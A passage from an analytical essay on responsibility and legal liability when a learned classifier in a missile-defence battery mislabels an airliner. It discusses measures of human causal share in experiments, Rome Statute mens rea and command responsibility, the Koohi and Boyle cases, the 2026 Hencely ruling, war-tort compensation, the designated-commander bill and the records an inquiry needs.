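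The numerator is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once we know the label. If the operator always follows the label, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If knowing the label doesn't help predict the decision, the share is 1.

Suppose half of 1,000 tracks are threats, and the classifier is as likely to mislabel a threat as a harmless object. The operator gets a clear view of half the tracks, picked at random, and always judges those correctly. For the rest, the operator follows the label.

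If the classifier is 80% accurate, it gets 200 labels wrong and the operator corrects 100 of them, so the decision differs from the label for 10% of the tracks. Labels and decisions each split evenly, so H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. The label and decision can agree in two ways, each with probability 0.45, and disagree in two ways, each with probability 0.05, so H(X,Y) is about 1.469 bits. The operator's share is (1.469 − 1) / 1, or about 47%.

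| Classifier accuracy | Wrong labels | Labels the operator corrects | H(X,Y) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 1.469 | 47% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 1.286 | 29% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 1.045 | 5% |

The operator does the same work in every row and corrects half the errors. The share falls only because the classifier makes fewer errors for the operator to correct.

In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, a fifth of the objects are targets. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the human share of responsibility falls below 20%. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". In their model, a human on the loop can have the same share as one in the loop, because both receive the same information and can decide either way.

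That result depends on ignoring time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. When there are too many tracks to review, the two modes lead to opposite errors. The model also assumes that the mix of tracks and the behaviour of the operator and machine stay stable, which is unlikely during an attack.

### How people behave and what they feel responsible for

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students who sorted rectangles into a longer and a shorter group, as if checking products in a factory. A red or green signal showed each student how the classifier had sorted the rectangle. The researchers made the sorting harder for half the students, and every student worked with both a poor and a good classifier.

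| Student's task | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% |

The human share fell with a better classifier, as the model predicts. The big exception was students given the hard task and a good classifier, who contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They overestimated their own ability and did worse than if they had just followed the signal. A larger human share is therefore not always good. At the port, it could mean that an operator is overruling correct labels.

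In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with a good classifier, but one version of the classifier was set to call far more items defective than the students' own incentives justified. With that version, the measured human share rose from 43% to 85%. Whoever sets a classifier's threshold therefore influences how much of the sorting is left to the operator.

Students also felt that they contributed less when the classifier was better. On the hard task, their average rating of their own contribution fell from 4.3 to 2.5 out of 7. When the researchers asked whether another person using the system "remains responsible", the average fell from 5.9 to 4.3. Douer and Meyer rescaled the scores and concluded that people judge themselves and others alike. But the questions were different, and a person can consistently believe that someone contributed little and is still responsible.

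In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system let them choose from six, four, two or one of six possible actions, and they could also reject them all. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. People with one available action felt less morally responsible than the others, but people with two felt as responsible as people with six. Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly, so those who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible instead.

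An "engage" button at step 2 also gives the operator a single action to accept or reject. But people rejected every action in only 44 of 2,800 decisions, and doing so could not save the drone. Holding fire does save an airliner, so the port's operator has a real choice as long as there is time and information to make it. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering pseudo-choices, which make oversight look meaningful when it is not.

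### Why causal influence is not blame

The formula measures how much an operator's decisions differ from the machine's labels, not whether the operator did the job properly. An operator who approves every hostile label without looking has a share of 0, because the label predicts the decision perfectly, but is still to blame if there were 70 seconds to check the flight feed. An operator who decides by flipping a coin has a share of 1, the highest possible, and is also to blame.

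Someone can also have a high share of responsibility without being to blame. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) works through a case that fits the port if we treat a "signal" as a threat. The classifier labels a track hostile, and the label alone implies a 72% chance that it is a threat. The operator's own evidence, perhaps a matching civil flight, puts the chance at 1%. Together, the label and the operator's evidence give an 8% chance. The operator holds fire, and the track turns out to be a missile.

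On their measure, the operator supplied 79% of the information behind the decision. To judge the decision itself, Douer and Meyer add a measure of how reasonable it was:

Reasonableness = e^U(chosen) / e^U(best)

Here U(chosen) is the expected value of the action the operator took, and U(best) is that of the best available action. With the payoffs in the example, holding fire has an expected value of 7.6 and firing has −8.4, so holding fire is the best action and scores 1. An operator who decides this way will still get 8% of such cases wrong, but is not at fault for those errors.

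Firing scores almost 0, but that depends on the units used for the payoffs. If every payoff were a hundred times smaller, the two actions would differ by 0.16 instead of 16, and firing would score about 0.85. The measure is therefore good for identifying the better action but poor for judging how bad a mistake was, unless investigators agree on the units beforehand.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* notes that people assigning blame also consider a person's authority, duties and chances to prevent the error, and which consequences were foreseeable. A commander who chose the system's mode and had the authority to close the air route could therefore be blamed more than a junior operator who had the same influence on the shot.

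### Does responsibility move upstream?

At step 1, a person decides what the track is, and the designers are responsible mainly for giving that person reliable radar data. At step 2, the designers also help decide what the track is. Even if the classifier learns its own rules, people still choose and label the training data, set the threshold and decide when the software is good enough to release.

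Suppose a company sells recordings of air traffic in which some light aircraft are mislabelled as drones. A classifier trained on them makes the same mistake, and the port battery shoots down a light aircraft. The company should have checked the labels if it knew the recordings would train a weapon, but it could hardly have foreseen the shootdown if it sold them for studying airport delays. Engineers who noticed the mistake and kept quiet are more to blame than the company in either case. If they warned the commander, who still left automatic fire on beside an airfield, the commander bears most of the blame.

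Moving from step 1 to step 2 therefore gives people earlier in the process new responsibilities without removing the operator's. In the model, the operator's causal share falls as the classifier improves. But an operator with 70 seconds and a working flight feed still has a duty to check it, and the designers now have a duty to find out where the classifier fails and tell its users.

Designers may not see this as part of their job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a gap in active responsibility, in which the people who build a system are unaware of their duties to those it affects, or unmotivated to fulfil them. Public blame may not correct this. In an experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants held the developer no more responsible when its software left the overseer only one choice.

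A designer can shift some responsibility to the commander by disclosing a weakness, but only if the commander can act on the disclosure. If the warning about light aircraft is buried in a long manual, or if the software does not let the commander exclude slow tracks near the airfield from automatic fire, the designer remains largely responsible for the next light aircraft the battery shoots down.

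## Legal liability and named accountability

A designer who buries a warning in a long manual may deserve much of the blame for a shootdown without being legally liable to the victims. Prosecutors can charge the operator or the commander, another state can bring a claim against the state that fired, and the families can sue the government or the manufacturer. Each route requires proof of something different, and all of them can fail when a crew fires at an airliner because it was mislabelled.

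### Why an honest mistake is seldom a war crime

Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* generally allows a conviction only if the accused acted with intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result of the act or been aware that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events".

Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but an operator at the port who presses "engage" because the screen shows a missile intends to destroy a missile. Under article 32 of the *Rome Statute*, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required mental element, and the article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. An operator who had 70 seconds and never looked at the flight feed has probably committed no war crime if he or she really believed the object was a missile. Carelessness is still evidence about what the operator believed. If air traffic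 control called three times to identify the airliner, a court may not accept that the operator believed the screen.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also convicted people who had acted recklessly, meaning that they knew of a serious risk and accepted it. Many lawyers think the wording of article 30 of the Rome Statute rules out convictions on that basis.

A commander who knows the classifier's error rate is in a different position from the operator. Suppose the commander leaves automatic fire on for a year during a long war, with 100 harmless objects tracked each day. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the classifier will label about 36 of them hostile over the year. A commander who has read the test report can hardly deny knowing that the battery will fire at some of them unless somebody stops it. A commander who switches the mode on for a single attack, with 700 harmless objects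 in the sky, accepts about an even chance of at least one false label. That risk is serious, but it is not knowledge that a mistake will happen. Leaving automatic fire on permanently brings a commander closer to criminal knowledge, though it is uncertain whether a court would add up the risks in this way. A commander who never opened the test report would also be harder to convict, which is a good reason to record who received it.

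National military law covers carelessness too. US courts-martial can convict someone of manslaughter for a death caused by culpable negligence, and of dereliction of duty for less serious neglect. An operator who read messages while the airliner approached could face either charge. But armed forces usually investigate themselves, and they may find it easier to prove a case against the person who pressed a button than against the several people who approved a poor classifier. Iran imprisoned ten people over Flight 752, while the United States disciplined nobody over the *Vincennes*.

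### Why command responsibility rarely helps

Under article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to act properly. The article applies only if somebody under the commander has committed a crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and an operator who made an honest mistake has not committed one. In either case, a commander who ignored bad test results is not liable under article 28, even though the words "should have known" seem to fit.

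Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded in *Mind the Gap* that existing legal mechanisms are "ill suited and inadequate" for fully autonomous weapons. This is largely right about criminal law, but the gap existed before such weapons. The crew of the *Vincennes* classified the airliner themselves, and it would have been just as hard to prosecute their honest mistake as a war crime. Automation adds a new source of honest mistakes and spreads the carelessness behind them among more people.

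Making negligence a war crime would close the gap, but it would expose many commanders to prosecution, because fatal accidents are common in war. Prosecutors might choose among them for political reasons. It would also be hard to justify punishing a careless missile crew but not a careless artillery crew. A narrower offence could cover switching on automatic fire outside its approved limits, or without having received the test results. A prosecutor would then have to prove what the commander did, but not that the commander intended to kill civilians.

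### What the state owes

A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, and a claim against it does not usually require proof that any individual is guilty. If a missile defence system shoots down a passenger aircraft, the shot is the state's act whether an operator approved it or the software fired by itself. If the shot broke international law, the state must make full reparation, which mainly means compensation when passengers have died.

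The state owes reparation only if it broke the law. If the crew had reasonable grounds to fire and took every feasible precaution, the state may have killed 150 passengers in wartime without breaking the law of war. The claimant also needs a court with jurisdiction. When Iran sued over Flight 655, the United States disputed the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction and later settled without accepting liability. Families usually depend on their own government to bring such a case, so if that government shot down the aircraft, they have to rely on the domestic courts.

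### The suit over Iran Air 655

Relatives of some of the passengers sued the United States for operating the *Vincennes* negligently. They also sued several companies that helped build Aegis, including General Electric and RCA, for defects in its design. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

The judges accepted that courts can review military operations, but the families lost because people can sue the US government only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives consent for many negligence claims but excludes those arising from the military's "combatant activities" in time of war. Although Congress had not declared war on Iran, the court held that an organised series of significant hostile encounters was enough to count as a time of war. It also held that tracking and identifying the aircraft were combatant activities,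 as was launching the missiles, and that the exclusion applied whether or not the crew had been careful.

The court gave three reasons for the exclusion: Congress did not want troops to hesitate in combat for fear of a lawsuit, compensating only the war victims harmed by negligence would make little sense, and few Americans would want to punish their own forces for defending themselves. The first reason is persuasive for a captain with minutes to decide, but much less so for an engineer with months to test a classifier.

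Although the companies had no immunity of their own, the Ninth Circuit held that in combat neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against. It reasoned that allowing a suit against the manufacturers would create the duty that Congress meant to exclude. The judges added that the airliner had taken off from a joint civil and military airport, flown near a combat zone and failed to communicate its civilian status. That last point seems inconsistent with the Navy's own recordings, which showed the aircraft transmitting a code of the type airliners use. Because the court upheld the dismissal, no jury considered whether Aegis was defective.

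In wartime, *Koohi* strongly protects a company that supplies a classifier. Labelling an aircraft is part of identifying the target, so the company may owe the passengers nothing for a wrong label, even if it built the software badly. The protection does not extend to peacetime. One of the court's arguments also fits a classifier poorly. The judges reasoned that Aegis was surely not meant to protect enemy forces or people associated with them, whereas a classifier at the port is partly meant to recognise airliners so that the battery does not fire on them.

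### The government contractor defence

Manufacturers have another defence, which also applies in peacetime. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned after a helicopter crash during training. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the justices held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

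1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that choosing a military design often means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess the government's choice. It also reasoned that suppliers would pass the cost of damages on to the government through higher prices.

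The first condition is easier to meet for older software than for a learned classifier. With Patriot's point system, an officer could approve the exact number of points an aircraft loses for leaving its corridor. A contract for a learned classifier might require only that it label no more than 1 in 1,000 harmless objects hostile, and leave the training to the company. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a similar example of a case the defence would not normally cover, in which the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity but does not specify how to build it. The company would have a stronger defence if officials also approved the training data and the threshold.

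The families would find it hard to prove that the classifier failed to conform. The contract allows one error in 1,000, so one mislabelled airliner is not enough evidence. The families would also need the test data or a long record of other labels, and the government or the company holds both.

The third condition gives a company a reason to disclose the weaknesses it finds, but little reason to look for them. For example, a company that never tested its classifier in storms has no storm errors to report. Justice Brennan complained in dissent that the defence would cover even blatant defects as long as the contractor had missed them, and that official approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp". The government can partly fix this by requiring storm tests in the contract, so that skipping them is a breach.

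*Boyle* also left it unclear how manufacturing defects should be treated, as the Congressional Research Service (2014) noted. In a helicopter, a manufacturing defect is a part that does not match the design. Mislabelled training data is harder to classify, because every copy of the software has the same fault, as with a design defect, but nobody chose the fault.

### The limit set in 2026

In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed contractors' protection from negligence suits in combat zones. *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* concerned a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, and the Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. Lower courts had dismissed an injured soldier's suit because the claim arose from combatant activities under military command. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three, holding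 that a combat setting protects a contractor from state negligence law only if the suit challenges conduct or a decision that can reasonably count as the military's own.

This ruling weakens *Koohi* without overturning it. *Hencely* was about a service contract rather than the design of a weapon, and the majority did not mention *Koohi*, although Fluor's *Brief for Respondents* (2025) had cited it. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the decision displaces broader tests that other appeals courts had used.

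For the port, the military is responsible for the decision to fire, but not for a fault that the supplier concealed or for software that exceeded the contract's error limit. A company sued over such a fault can no longer defend itself simply by saying that a battle was going on, but it can still argue, as in *Koohi*, that it owed the passengers no duty of care. Nobody knows yet how courts will treat a death caused by both the supplier's fault and the military's decision.

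Justice Alito's dissent warned that, because the government is immune from such suits, a contractor under a rule like South Carolina's may have to pay all the compensatory damages even when the military was also at fault. A contractor that a jury found 10% to blame for $150 million in damages could owe the full amount. Alito also expected the parties to demand secret documents and question officers about their decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider their prices. If prices rose, the government would at least see what an unreliable classifier costs.

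Congress could settle the matter by statute. It redirected lawsuits away from contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme, and it could do the same for missile defence contractors. But if it sent the families' claims to the government without also removing the combat exclusion, the families would recover nothing from either the contractors or the government.

### Making states pay without proof of a crime

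*War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) proposes an international system in which states would pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the act was lawful. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. War torts would exist alongside war crimes, so a prosecutor could still charge anyone who attacked civilians on purpose. The families at the port would have to show that the battery killed their relatives, but not what the operator believed.

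Payment could also encourage precautions. Suppose a state had to pay $1 million for each civilian killed, and its battery had a 2% chance of hitting an airliner carrying 150 civilians during an attack. The state would expect to pay an average of $3 million per attack. A live link to air traffic control that halved the chance would save an average of $1.5 million per attack, giving the state a financial reason to install the link even if the law did not require it.

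One objection is that the payments might push the defending state towards holding fire too often. It would pay if the battery shot down the airliner, but if the battery held fire and a missile killed 20 people at the port, any payment would be due from the attacker. However, governments already have strong political reasons to protect their own people, so the payments might correct a bias against foreign passengers instead of creating a new bias.

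States may also refuse to join because they see compensation as an admission of guilt. The 1996 settlement suggests that they will sometimes pay if they don't have to admit guilt. The proposal also covers only armed conflict, which is a bigger limitation for missile defence. Families of people killed in peacetime would need a similar right under the law that applies then.

### Would a named commander have the knowledge and the power?

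Compensation can be paid without anyone having to explain what happened. S. 4697, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Adam Schiff, would require a "designated commander" for each engagement or class of engagements. This officer would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force" and would be accountable under military and international law regardless of how much AI contributed.

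The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. At the port, that could be a general several levels above the battery. The general may be able to ask for the air route to be closed or to delay a software update, but probably does not know that a storm is pushing airliners off their route. The battery's commander can see the storm but may be unable to change the classifier's threshold.

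Other clauses reduce the mismatch. Designated commanders would receive training on the system's limits, and the system could not widen its range of targets or its area of operation without human authorisation. But the bill would give operators real-time information about data quality without requiring that the designated commander see it.

Naming an officer does not change what a prosecutor must prove either. The officer would be accountable under existing law, so an honest mistake remains a defence if the charge requires intent. The clause is still useful because investigators would know from the first day whom to question.

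Naming the officer who signs the order to switch on automatic fire would work better. That officer would need the test results for the current software in local traffic and weather, and the power to exclude parts of the sky, return the battery to step 2, and refuse the mode without damage to their career. Someone else should answer by name for the threshold and the approval to field the weapon, because if one officer answers for everything, the moral crumple zone moves from the operator to the commander.

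### The records an inquiry needs

S. 4697 would require records of target selection data, decision logic and human actions, detailed enough for a later review. For a missile defence, that should include at least the following:

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Raw data from each sensor, and the alignment of the equipment | Whether the track's position, height and speed were right |
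| Software version, threshold and settings | Whether the battery was using the software that testers had approved |
| Each classification, its confidence and its source | When the label changed, and whether another unit supplied it |
| Active mode, weapons control status and limits in force | Whether the system had permission to fire by itself |
| Alerts and displays as the crew saw them | What the operator could have noticed |
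| Orders, voice traffic and button presses | Who decided, and what they knew |

Every log entry needs a timestamp from the same clock. If the alert reached the screen 60 seconds into a 70-second window, the operator had 10 seconds to respond. A log that records only when the software produced the alert would make the operator look negligent.

"Decision logic" needs special care with a learned classifier, because the classifier has no list of rules to print. The unit should keep an exact copy of the software so that investigators can run it on the same sensor data and check that it produces the same label. They can then change one input at a time. If the label switches from missile to airliner when they move the track back onto the air route, the track's position off the route is a likely cause of the error.

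The records should also cover shots that the crew stopped, and somebody outside the unit should hold a copy. Investigators with security clearance can examine the thresholds and publish their findings without disclosing the figures, so secrecy need not prevent an inquiry. Families who sue are in a weaker position, because the government can ask the court to exclude the evidence as a state secret.

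### Who would answer at the port

Suppose an American battery defends a port in the United States. A storm pushes a foreign airliner off its route, the software labels it a missile, and the battery shoots it down, killing 150 people. At steps 2 and 3 this happens during a war, and at step 4 on a quiet day in peacetime. The airliner flies at 250 metres per second, so at step 3 the commander must have extended automatic fire to tracks that slow.

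| Who | Main duty | Step 2, in war | Step 3, in war | Step 4, in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meet the specification and disclose known weaknesses | Probably not liable if it did both; if not, a suit is possible but *Koohi* may block it | The same | *Boyle* may protect it, but *Koohi* does not |
| Tester | Test in storms and civil traffic, and report what the tests left out | Discipline for a careless or false report | The same, if the report overstated how well the software works without approval | The same, if the report ignored how errors add up over months |
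| Approving official | Allow only the uses that the tests support | Little, if operators have a second source of information | Discipline for approving automatic fire at slow tracks without evidence | Most exposed, for approving permanent fire beside an air route |
| Commander | Set limits that suit the traffic and weather | Discipline if the crew was untrained or had no flight feed | Possible negligence charge for ignoring the storm | Possible manslaughter charge if he or she knew the error rate |
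| Operator | Check the track when there is time | Possible negligence charge if the feed worked and he or she ignored it | The same, but only if the system waited long enough to be stopped | The same, though months of dull watches make a lapse easier to excuse |
| State | Take precautions, investigate and compensate | Owes reparation if the crew skipped feasible checks; immune in US courts | Owes reparation if precautions before the attack were inadequate; immune in US courts | Probably in breach of the Chicago Convention; a suit in US courts is possible but uncertain |

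The families could not normally sue the tester, the official, the commander or the operator personally, because US law generally makes the government the defendant when federal employees are negligent on duty. At step 4, the combat exclusion would no longer protect the government. Its lawyers would probably argue instead that deploying the battery was a policy choice, since the Federal Tort Claims Act also excludes claims over officials' discretionary decisions. That argument is weaker if the crew broke a specific order, such as an order to turn off automatic fire during storms.

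At step 2 the operator's conduct matters most, because the operator had 70 seconds and could have withheld approval. At step 3 an inquiry should start with the commander's order and ask whether the storm was already visible when the commander signed it. At step 4 the error had been predictable for months, so the official who approved permanent automatic fire and the commander who left it on have the most to explain.

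The answer changes if the developer had found the storm errors and left them out of its report. The tester, the official and the commander could then say they had relied on false information. The developer would lose the *Boyle* defence, because it had failed to warn the government of a danger it knew about. In wartime the families might still lose under *Koohi*. If they did, only the government could make the developer pay, by suing for breach of contract or fraud, and the families would receive none of the money unless the government chose to share it.
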